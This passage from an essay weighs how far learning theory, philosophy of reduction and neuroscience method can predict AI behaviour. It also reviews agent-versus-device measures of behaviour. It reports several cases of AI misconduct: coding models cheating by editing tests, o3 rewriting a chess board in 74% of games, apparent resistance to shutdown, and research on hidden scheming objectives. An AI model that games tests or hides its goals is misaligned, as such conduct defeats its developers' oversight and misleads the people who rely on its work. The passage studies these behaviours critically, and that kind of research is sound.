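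These results depend on the network having two layers. With a single layer, the equation has no factor of $a$, so every distinction reaches half strength at about $0.69\tau$, however strong it is, and every answer moves steadily towards the right one. The timing also depends on the starting weights. If $a_0$ were a thousand times smaller, the two half-learning times would be $2.49\tau$ and $6.91\tau$. Two networks that start from different small random weights end up with different individual neurons but nearly the same pattern of similarity among items. If they start from large random weights, they learn the same outputs, but their similarity patterns differ. So even here, the theory predicts properties that many sets of weights can share, not the individual neurons.

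The theory also predicts what a network will fail to learn. Suppose that a category covers $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items in the data and $K_f$ of the $N_f$ properties. Items in the category have each of its properties with probability $p$, while the background probability is $q$. A network like this one learns the category only if

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} > 1$$

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$, the first fraction equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a value of about 1.26, and the network learns it imperfectly. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a value of 0.71, and the network doesn't learn it at all.

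The match with children is only qualitative. Saxe and colleagues generated their hierarchical data with a model in which properties pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate, rather than measuring what children encounter. The network learns the strongest distinctions first, and these aren't always the broadest. Saxe and colleagues also construct data in which a middle level, such as birds, is stronger than the level above it. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary networks. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network showed the same order, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then individual items. Simon and colleagues also say that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones. But Saxe and colleagues say that their network captures very little of what people do with meaning. It can't handle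 context, work out what causes what, or attribute beliefs to others.

The meaning in this derivation comes from the labels people gave the rows and columns, not from the arithmetic. The mathematics gives a distinction of strength 3, and we call it "animal versus plant" because we can read the labels. A language model's training text doesn't come with labels of this kind.

### Scaling laws

Realistic networks are too complicated to solve in this way, but some of their overall statistics follow simple rules. The best known concern the test loss, which is the loss on examples held back from training. Simon and colleagues report that, within a family of similar architectures, the final test loss follows a power law in the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For size, for example,

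$$L = c N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Every tenfold increase in $N$ then multiplies the loss by the same factor. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, that factor would be $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit the line, and forecast the loss of a much larger one.

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. Proposed explanations attribute it to the structure of the data, but the architecture and the learning rule may also affect the exponent. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet predict exponents reliably in realistic settings. A forecast from a scaling law can therefore be accurate without explaining the result, as can a forecast of GPT-5's cheating rate based on similar tasks.

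The loss is also an average, so it can hide what people care about. In *Countdown-Code*, only a few of the worked examples contained cheating solutions, so they would barely affect the average loss. But after reinforcement learning, one of the models trained on those examples cheated on almost every puzzle. Someone could have forecast the loss on the examples exactly without foreseeing this.

### Learning rates that carry over

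Theory has had more direct practical success with training settings. Developers can often afford to train a very large model only once, so they can't try many learning rates on it. Small models were a poor guide to the best rate for large ones when networks were set up in the usual way. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by a team that included Microsoft researchers, gives the example of a simple image classifier whose best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold as its width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, rose from 256 to 8,192.

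The smallest case that shows the problem is a linear network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, one input number and one output number:

$$f(x) = V^\top U x$$

The entries of $U$ usually start at around 1 and those of $V$ at around $1/\sqrt{n}$. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the output weights $V$ change by $\theta U$, where $\theta$ depends on the training example and the loss. This adds a term $\theta U^\top U x$ to the output. Since $U^\top U$ is the sum of $n$ squares of around 1, it is about $n$, so the added term is about ten times as large in a network ten times as wide.

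The remedy is to start the entries of $V$ at around $1/n$, divide the learning rate for $V$ by $n$, and multiply the one for $U$ by $n$. The extra term becomes $\theta U^\top U x/n$, which is about $\theta x$ at any width, and the other terms stay bounded too. Lowering the learning rate everywhere wouldn't work, because some parts of a large network, such as the vectors that represent words, would hardly learn. Simon and colleagues trace the remedy to a study of networks of infinite width. Every scaling that neither blows up nor stops learning altogether either keeps the network's internal features frozen during training or lets them go on changing, as this one does.

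With the remedy in place, the best learning rate stays almost the same as the network gets wider, so developers can find it on a small model. The team tested this on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights. Using settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When the team copied the small model's settings without rescaling, training broke down. They also used a model with 40 million weights to choose settings for a version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model, which reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a version retrained with the original settings. This second comparison is weaker because the retrained version mistakenly used a different type of attention, the mechanism that relates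 words to one another, and the new model used higher numerical precision.

*Tensor Programs V* ends with a puzzle that matters for predicting behaviour. Its method, which uses a small model to find the best training settings for a large one, is useful only if the two models share their best settings but learn different functions. Otherwise nobody would need the large model. So the best learning rate settles quickly as networks grow, while the learned function, which determines what the model does, settles much more slowly. The paper leaves the reason unexplained. The theory succeeds with the learning rate, but people who want to predict behaviour need to know about the learned function.

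### The path of gradient descent

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predicted the path that the weights take during training. Gradient descent steps downhill on a loss landscape, which has a height for every setting of the weights. Sharpness, $S$, measures how tightly the landscape curves in its most curved direction. In a simple valley with loss $\frac{1}{2}Sx^2$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the position $x$, measured from the bottom, by $1-\eta S$. With a learning rate of 0.01, a sharpness of 150 gives −0.5, so the weights jump across the valley but land closer to the bottom each time. A sharpness of 250 gives −1.5, so each jump lands further up the opposite side. The jumps grow when sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

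Real training often goes above the threshold, although textbook analyses assume that it stays below. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image network at this learning rate, the sharpness rose to 200 after about 2,900 steps, the weights bounced harder and harder, and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell back below 200 and the bouncing died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long run.

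The bouncing itself brings the sharpness down. Suppose that the weights are a distance $x$ from the valley floor $\bar{w}$, in the most curved direction $u$. The slope there is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar{w}) + xSu + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\nabla S(\bar{w})$$

Over many bounces, $x$ is positive as often as negative, so the middle term averages out. But $x^2$ is never negative, so the last term remains, and it pushes the weights steadily towards places where the landscape curves less. Averaging over the bounces gives a smooth path, which Cohen and colleagues call a central flow:

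$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(t)\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2(t)$ is the average squared size of the bounces. While the sharpness is at the threshold, only one value of $\sigma^2(t)$ will keep it there, so that value can be calculated. When the sharpness is below the threshold, $\sigma^2(t)$ is zero and the weights flow downhill. The general version handles bouncing in several directions at once.

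Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures, including a transformer, using images and a sorting task. The real weights generally stayed close to the flow, much closer than to a flow without the curvature penalty. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the bounces, although individual bounces can be chaotic. The flow works less well at high learning rates and in networks whose nonlinear steps have sharp corners. The researchers derived the flow informally, and only for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas developers normally use small random batches.

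Computing the flow takes much more work than the training it predicts, so Cohen and colleagues could test it only on small networks. It is useful because it shows what the learning rate does. A higher rate moves the weights faster and also confines them to a flatter part of the landscape. The derivation doesn't assume that the loss comes from a neural network, so it should apply to architectures nobody has invented yet. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, it can't show how the curvature penalty affects what the network learns.

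### Stages set by the landscape

The deep linear network learns in steps, separated by long stretches when little seems to happen. Singular learning theory, which builds on the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work, is a broader account of training. In the version that Simon and colleagues describe, training passes through stages with abrupt transitions between them, and the geometry of the loss landscape determines what the stages are.

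The important geometric property is how much room there is around a good solution. Take a network with two weights, $x$ and $y$. If the loss is $x^2+y^2$, its surface is a bowl, and halving the tolerated error halves the area of acceptable weights. If the loss is just $x^2$, its surface is a trough along which $y$ can vary freely, and halving the tolerated error removes only about 29% of the area. The learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how quickly the area shrinks, and is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the trough. A lower $\lambda$ means that more settings of the weights do nearly as well, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

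Watanabe's theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs up all possible settings of the weights in the light of the data. After $n$ examples, this learner favours the region of the landscape with the smallest value of, approximately,

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Suppose that a simple region has a loss of 0.11 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while a more complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 30. With few examples, the learner favours the simple region despite its higher loss. At around 20,000 examples, it moves to the complicated region. The geometry determines when this stage transition happens.

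Gradient descent follows one path through the loss landscape and isn't a Bayesian learner, so the claim that its stages match the theory's needs separate support. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a local version of the learning coefficient as one quantity that might distinguish the stages. The agenda leaves open whether measuring this quantity during training could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

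### Questions about behaviour

Apart from the linear network's answers, these results describe coarse aggregates: a loss averaged over many examples, a best learning rate, a smoothed path. Simon and colleagues warn that learning mechanics is too low-level for questions of meaning. Their example is a function that tells cats from dogs by the pixels in a photograph. Nobody can write down such a function, which is why people invented deep learning, and a function that detects cheating would be no easier to write. Simon and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability will supply the meaningful categories, and that learning mechanics will in turn help define them more firmly, beginning with what counts as a feature.

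Theorists can already ask questions about behaviour that someone has defined as a measurable quantity, such as cheating, which Khalifa and colleagues define as a passed test with wrong arithmetic. They could ask what share of cheating examples in the training data is enough to make a model cheat, or how the success rate of honest attempts affects when a model goes back to rewriting its tests. No theory gives those numbers yet. The second question concerns reinforcement learning, in which the data change as the model changes, whereas the solvable cases mostly assume fixed data. AISI lists an extension to reinforcement learning among the problems on which it knows of no earlier work.

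Behaviour is even harder to predict in situations unlike the training data. As AISI points out, infinitely many functions fit any training set but differ elsewhere, and the architecture and learning rule, among other things, determine which one a network learns. The linear network is simple enough that theorists can work out its function, and so how it will extend a new property to an oak. For large language models, AISI says that most explanations of failures in new situations are stories told afterwards, such as that the model relied on a brittle shortcut. A theorem about subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, is a rare result that applies to new behaviour in advance.

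AISI wants a theory that could forecast when a model is likely to develop "scheming tendencies", meaning that it secretly works towards goals its developers didn't intend. It asks whether researchers can define a statistic that rises when a model has an internal objective that differs from the training objective and is hiding it. Learning theory could then try to predict the point in training, or the model size, at which the statistic would jump. But "objective" and "hiding" describe a model as an agent, and no one has yet defined them in terms of weights, data or loss, so learning theory has no quantity to forecast.

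## What psychology and neuroscience show about replacing one level with another

To forecast hidden objectives, learning theory would need a *bridge law*, which ties a term in one science to a term in a more basic science. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives a simple example. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and from these identities they can derive the cooks' rule. They can also predict the reaction with an acid too dangerous to taste.

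Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether neuroscience could replace psychology. Neuroscientists have since tested their methods on a machine whose workings were already known.

### Why money has no physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, set out what a reduction to physics would take. Suppose that a science such as economics or psychology has a law that situations of type $S_1$ bring about situations of type $S_2$. To reduce it, physicists would need a bridge law for each type and a physical law that connects the results:

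$$S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1, \qquad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2, \qquad P_1 \rightarrow P_2$$

Fodor's subtitle, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*. He accepts that every event in economics or psychology is also a physical event, but denies that physics must have a type to match every type in those sciences.

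Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques. A physical description of all these payments would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or". It would also have to include every form of money people might invent, because a law must hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. People now also pay by changing numbers in a bank's computer, and economists did not have to change how they talk about payments.

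Fodor expects psychology to resemble economics. A brain may achieve the same psychological end through many different neural processes, and a computer might fit a psychological description without having any neurons. He credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with pointing out that if one such machine is possible, a vast number are, since people can build equivalent machines out of practically anything. Fodor doesn't claim to have proved his case. He thinks it is possible, but very unlikely, that every psychological type corresponds to a physical type.

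Biologists have found real examples of multiple realisability. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) describes how barn owls and gerbils locate sounds in the dark. The owl's brain has delay lines, which hold back the signal from one ear, and cells that respond when signals from both ears arrive together, so the direction of the sound determines which cells respond. Gerbils use a different procedure and a different circuit. Someone who assumed that gerbils use the owl's circuit would be wrong about how they locate sounds, but "it turns towards the sound" would be a fair prediction for both animals.

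Fodor's argument counts against a single translation that works for every mind, but each species, or each network, could still have its own lower-level theory.

### Two kinds of jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical structures. Suppose a geologist checks many jade samples, finds that they are all green, and then learns that they were all jadeite. She has good evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. So "jade is green" isn't much of a law, because evidence about one kind of jade doesn't support it for the other.

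Kim argued that if Fodor is right that pain or belief has many unlike physical bases, we can learn little about creatures with one basis by studying creatures with another. There would be no general laws of pain, only a human psychology, an octopus psychology and so on, each of which could reduce to its own physical basis.

Kim's objection fits jade better than money. A shopkeeper who learns how customers behave with banknotes also learns something about how they will behave with cheques, because people treat both as money. But it isn't obvious why physically different things should ever fall into such reliable patterns. Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009) takes its title from a question Fodor asked while defending himself against Kim. Fodor was sure the patterns exist but admitted he couldn't explain why.

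The evidence about trained networks is mixed. Letting models hand back an impossible task reduced cheating much more in GPT-5 than in Claude Opus 4.1, so "models that want the tests to pass" looks like jade, a single name for two different minerals. The Go programs are closer to money, which works the same way whatever it is made of. KataGo and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained use quite different types of network, but both were vulnerable to the ring trick. If self-play causes this weakness, their shared training explains why they both have it.

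### A theory that might be false

Paul Churchland went further than Kim in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He treated *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as a theory with laws, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. A theory can be false, and Churchland thought this one probably is. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, how infants learn before they have language, or how people catch a ball, and that it has barely improved since the ancient Greeks. He also argued that its categories don't connect with those of physics, chemistry and biology, which increasingly connect with each other. He expected a mature neuroscience to displace it, much as chemistry displaced alchemy.

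He also answered the argument from multiple realisability with an example from alchemy. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by the spirits in them. An alchemist could have said that "having the spirit of mercury" was a functional state, which different substances realise in different ways, and that no theory of particles could refute it. This defence would have protected a false theory from a better one.

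Churchland's weakest complaint about folk psychology is that it doesn't explain sleep. A rule can explain very little and still be true, as the cooks' rule about baking soda is. Folk psychology should be judged on what people use it for, which is mostly predicting what someone will do next. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, quotes Fodor's view that its success at this is beyond rational dispute. More than forty years after Churchland's paper, neuroscientists have no rival method for predicting something like whether Mrs Gardner's husband will bring wine to dinner.

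Successful prediction doesn't show that the things a theory mentions exist, though. In 1824, the engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. He derived this by treating heat as a fluid, called caloric, that flows from hot bodies to cold ones without being used up. No such fluid exists, but physicists kept his result.

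Folk psychology's record of success also comes almost entirely from people, with some from animals. It has no such long record with neural networks, and it has already failed badly on KataGo. So even if Churchland is wrong about people, he could be right about some AI systems.

### What happened to temperature and memory

Temperature had a better fate than caloric. Kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules, shows how. Take a cubic box with sides of length $L$ that holds $N$ molecules of mass $m$. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed $v_x$ bounces back, which gives the wall a push of $2mv_x$, and it returns after a time $2L/v_x$. Its average force on the wall is therefore $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up all the molecules, dividing by the area of the wall and allowing for three equivalent directions of motion gives

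$$pV = \tfrac{1}{3} N m \overline{v^2}$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ is the volume and $\overline{v^2}$ is the average squared speed. Experiments on thin gases had already shown that $pV = N k T$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is a constant. The two agree if

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m \overline{v^2} = \tfrac{3}{2} k T$$

A bridge law ties temperature to the average energy of molecules' motion, which let physicists derive the old gas law instead of discarding it. The lower-level theory also improved the old law by explaining why dense gases depart from it. Real molecules take up space and attract each other. Engineers still use thermometers because tracking the molecules is impractical.

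Fodor counts the molecular theory of heat among reduction's successes, but temperature is multiply realisable too. The light inside a hot oven has a temperature and contains no molecules. Physicists cover both cases with a more general definition, $1/T = \partial S/\partial E$, in which $1/T$ is the rate at which a system's entropy $S$ (roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are open to it) grows with its energy $E$. This definition explains why energy flows from a hotter thing to a colder one, whatever they are made of. Multiple realisability didn't prevent a reduction here, and Kim's worry doesn't arise, because physicists know why unlike systems obey the same law. A comparable reduction of goals would have to explain what different networks with the same goal have in common that makes them act alike.

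Findings at a lower level can change a psychological concept without eliminating it, as happened with memory. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult at first. He got better at it over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before. Anyone who thought of memory as one ability would have predicted no improvement.

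Psychologists now distinguish declarative memory, for facts and events, from procedural memory, for skills. These two concepts predict better than the single concept of memory did, and they are still psychological concepts, not names of brain regions. Brain damage had impaired one ability and spared the other, but researchers needed behavioural tests to discover this.

Belief may be open to the same treatment. Shevlin discusses Capgras delusion, in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative but don't work out the implications, such as who did it and why. Some philosophers place the delusion somewhere between belief and imagination. Shevlin suggests describing belief along several dimensions, including how far it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs in reasoning. A chatbot could then count as having unusual beliefs, many of which last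 only as long as one conversation. Someone using an agent model would therefore expect the chatbot to forget a correction when the user starts a new conversation.

### Donkey Kong transistors

These philosophical arguments mostly concern what a finished neuroscience could do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's current methods on a system that people already understand completely. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. They treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

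"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip that ran three video games. Jonas and Kording first disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 or so were needed by some games but not others. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and no circuit is specific to a game. But a neuroscientist who saw only the lesion results might wrongly conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

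| Method borrowed from neuroscience | Result on the chip | What people know from the chip's design |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | Some transistors seem specific to one game | They do general jobs such as adding |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | None of the five that Jonas and Kording display is directly related to brightness |
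| Average the activity in each region | Different regions have different rhythms, much like brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) seems not to affect the registers (small stores for numbers) | It does affect them |
| Compress all the activity into six signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The match is real but says little about how the chip processes information |

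The methods found structure, and some of it was correct. But none of the analyses came near the description that computer science students learn, which Jonas and Kording considered a satisfying answer. In that description, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out by changing its stored numbers or acting on the outside world, and then fetches the next one.

Lack of data can't have been the reason. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of it per second, without noise, and could predict every transistor's next state. Like Dennett's Martian, Jonas and Kording could foresee everything the chip would do on the runs they simulated, but they doubt that the lesion results would carry over to other games. Someone who knows the fetch-execute cycle, by contrast, has a description that holds for any program.

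In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording suggest that searching for a particular circuit might work better. A researcher who understood binary numbers could look for an adder by controlling the inputs to one part of the chip. They also caution that brains differ greatly from processors, that their study used only standard methods, and that the games were just starting up, with nobody playing.

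Interpretability researchers can do to a network what Jonas and Kording did to the chip, and they run a similar risk of naming a part after the one behaviour they tested. The task-badness pattern affected cheating on impossible coding tasks but not on the office task, so calling it a cheating pattern after the first experiment would have been the same mistake as calling a transistor the Donkey Kong transistor. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did better than a blind search because they started from a guess about what leads up to cheating and then tested the pattern on a second kind of cheating.

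### Starting with behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues think the study of the chip went wrong before any analysis began, because nobody had asked what the chip was for. An engineer who wanted to copy the console would first watch the games, noting the shapes and colours on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does. She would then ask what the chip has to do to produce all this. She would need the answer to know which of the many patterns in the transistors deserved attention.

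Krakauer and colleagues borrow a comparison from Marr, who said that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone. Researchers have to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings before they know what to ask about a feather, and examining an ostrich feather would not lead them to discover flight. Krakauer and colleagues argue mainly that researchers should study behaviour before neurons, in most cases but not all.

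Parkinson's disease is a good example. Loss of the brain chemical dopamine makes patients move slowly, and medication that raises dopamine partly reverses this for a while. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain why less dopamine means slower movement. Experiments on how patients move suggested that they weigh effort and accuracy differently and have less implicit motivation to move fast. Researchers then designed a matching experiment for mice and found cells whose activity varies with how vigorously the mice move. Suppressing those cells made the mice move less vigorously.

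The same example shows that a lower-level finding can be useful without a theory of behaviour, since a doctor can prescribe the medication without knowing why it works. Similarly, a developer who removes cheating solutions from the training data, or subtracts the task-badness pattern, may get a more honest coding model before anyone understands its motives, if it has any. But the developer won't know in which new situations the fix will fail.

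Krakauer and colleagues are more critical of research on mirror neurons, which fire in a monkey's brain both when it performs an action and when it watches another individual perform the same action. Some researchers concluded that the watching monkey understands the other's intention, though the firing doesn't show understanding and nobody had run a separate behavioural test for it. Naming a network's internal pattern after a mental state risks the same mistake.

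Their warning about unnatural experiments may matter most for AI. An unnatural test can produce a reliable response that has little to do with the behaviour of interest. For example, weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field that they produce. For years, researchers studied this by distorting the field across the whole fish. But prey distorts only a small patch, and the fish treat the wider distortions as communication from other fish. When researchers imitated prey, they found that the fish's brain filters the two kinds of signal differently.

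The Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* notes that most psychologists probably found the message obvious, while neuroscientists began to debate it at once. Krakauer and colleagues add that lower-level explanations don't "explain away" higher levels, but their evidence for this is thinner. Their cases show that neuroscientists needed behavioural concepts to find the right circuits, but not that anyone will still need those concepts once the circuits are known. The example of temperature suggests that people may keep them anyway.

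### Where networks differ from brains

Networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can read every weight, copy the whole network, edit it and run it again. They can test a model on the same situation a thousand times, changing one word each time, which nobody can do with a person, who would remember the earlier attempts. They can also repeat the training with changes, as Khalifa and colleagues did when they trained models with and without the examples of cheating. They know the equation that updates the weights, whereas nobody has a comparably complete account of how learning changes a brain.

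These advantages help at every level. Rerunning a model with altered instructions is an agent-level experiment, and it gives cleaner results than most of psychology. The chip study shows that access to the internals isn't enough by itself, since Jonas and Kording could also read and alter everything. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) applies the argument of Krakauer and colleagues to language models for much the same reason. Knowing the training equation is an advantage the chip didn't offer, but it is still of limited use for forecasting behaviour.

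Kim's proposal to give each species its own lower-level theory also suits networks better than people. Every copy of a model has the same weights, whereas people's brains differ, so a circuit-level finding about one copy holds for all of them. But developers keep replacing their models, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

Agent-level prediction works better for people than for neural networks. Dennett's procedure starts from familiar desires, and this suits people because they share bodies and an evolutionary history. Networks share neither, but they learn from text that people wrote, so they often talk as if they had human desires, which can mislead. Shevlin describes a test in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending-machine business in its offices. The model announced that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.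 A human shopkeeper who said that would probably turn up, but the model had no body and could not.

### Lessons from talking apes

People have overestimated the minds of other creatures before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming in AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimp called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Francine Patterson, who raised a gorilla called Koko, announced in 1978 that language was no longer exclusive to humans. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimp, Nim, until he reviewed the videos and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace asked whether a chimp might simply produce signs until it got a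 treat, a possibility the earlier enthusiasts had not ruled out.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming, including relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and using mental vocabulary that the results don't justify. In one study, researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked which came from evaluations. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts differs from recognising one's own situation. For example, a network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

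Another study reported how often models cheated at chess against a strong program. The model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly.

Summerfield and colleagues propose a test for the more dramatic results. In many experiments, a model receives one goal and then encounters a conflicting one, such as an order to shut down. When it wavers, researchers report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues would give a model the same kind of conflict over which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as often, contradictory instructions explain the result better than self-preservation does. They also compare a model with an actor who plays a gangster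 convincingly, because nobody can infer from the performance how the actor will behave off stage.

Their criticism is narrower than it may sound. They don't deny that AI systems could scheme, and they grant that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI capabilities are growing fast and a chimp's aren't. They would let researchers use mental vocabulary, but ask them to say what a word commits them to and then check it. Deception, for instance, requires that the model keep an accurate picture of the facts while it misleads someone about them. Several of their rival explanations, such as "it was following instructions", are themselves agent models, so their advice mostly favours comparing agent models properly over giving them up. Zhong and colleagues partly did this when they tested coding models on ordinary tasks, counted how often the models cheated and varied the instructions.

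Others reject mental descriptions of language models because, they say, the models only predict the next word or multiply matrices. Shevlin calls this the architectural redundancy argument: a complete description of the algorithm makes a mental description superfluous. He replies, using Marr's levels, that descriptions at different levels don't compete. A complete account of the nerves that detect heat wouldn't show that people don't feel warm, and if the argument worked against language models, it would work against human minds too.

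This shows that having a lower-level description is no reason to drop a higher-level one, but not that the higher-level one is any good. An alchemist could have made the same point about levels to defend alchemy. Shevlin mentions Churchland's position only to set it aside. Whether a mental description is useful depends on what it predicts.

Shevlin also takes from the argument the idea that some mental concepts depend on mechanism more than others. About 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, yet many of them do well on tasks such as imagining an object from another angle, apparently with less use of the brain's visual networks. Psychologists describe these people as managing without imagery rather than having a different kind of it. Shevlin calls concepts like imagery, nausea and pain "deep", and doubts that they apply to current AI. He calls belief and desire "shallow", since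 people attribute them mainly from stable patterns of behaviour. If he is right, a discovery about a model's circuits could more easily show that the model has no pain than that it has no goals.

He takes another objection, which he calls causal redundancy, more seriously. Language models learned from text in which people describe their feelings, so they would describe feelings whether or not they had any, and their reports are poor evidence about what is inside them. The objection has less force against an agent model based on what a system does. Training may explain how a coding model came to edit tests, but something in the trained network still has to select the edit. An observer can ask whether "it wants the tests to pass" describes that process well enough to predict what the model will do in the next case.

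## Measuring whether a system is well described as an agent

An observer who thinks that a coding model wants the tests to pass can check this by comparing how well that description predicts the model's behaviour with how well a description without wants does. Researchers have quantified this comparison in several ways. Most build on Dennett's intentional stance, and one measures the gain in prediction in bits, much as Dennett did for the noisy bars in "Real Patterns".

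### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer calculates how probable the observed actions are under each kind of description, then uses Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent.

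For example, suppose a robot is in a maze of 16 cells, each holding a different object, with only one route between any two cells. So whichever object the robot is after, each cell has exactly one best move. The robot can try to go up, down, left or right. We watch 20 moves, and 18 are the best move towards the lamp.

If a description gives a move probability $p$, recording that move costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions cost less. A description on which the robot moves at random gives every move a probability of ¼, which costs 2 bits a move and 40 bits in all. The agent description first has to name one of 16 possible goals, which costs 4 bits. Suppose it adds that the robot takes the best move 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three moves at random. Each best move then costs about 0.152 bits and each mistake about 4.907 bits:

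$$4 + 18 \times 0.152 + 2 \times 4.907 \approx 16.55 \text{ bits}$$

Each bit saved doubles the odds against random movement. If we thought the two descriptions equally likely at the start, those odds are now about eleven million to one.

But suppose the lamp was always to the right, so that all 18 best moves were to the right. The device rule "usually go right" takes 2 bits to name one of four directions, plus the same 12.55 bits for the moves, for a total of 14.55 bits. The odds are then four to one in favour of the device. Watching the robot longer under the same conditions won't change the odds, because the two descriptions give every move the same probability.

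To tell the two descriptions apart, we have to move the lamp. Say we swap it with an object on the left, and 18 of the next 20 moves go left while the other two go up or down. The agent description needs another 12.55 bits for these moves, and "usually go right" needs 98.1. We could patch the rule to "right before the swap, left after it", which takes 2 more bits for the second direction and ties with the agent description at a total of 29.1 bits. If we then put the lamp above the robot and the robot goes up, the rule needs a third direction and the agent description is ahead by 2 bits. Its lead grows by 2 bits with each further direction. The agent description also let us predict each change before the robot moved, whereas we could write the patches only afterwards.

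Orseau and colleagues ran their comparison on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions could react to whatever was in front of the triangle and to its last move, which allows about 280 trillion rules. They averaged over many possible error rates instead of fixing the rate at 10%. The table gives their results, converted to bits.

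| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
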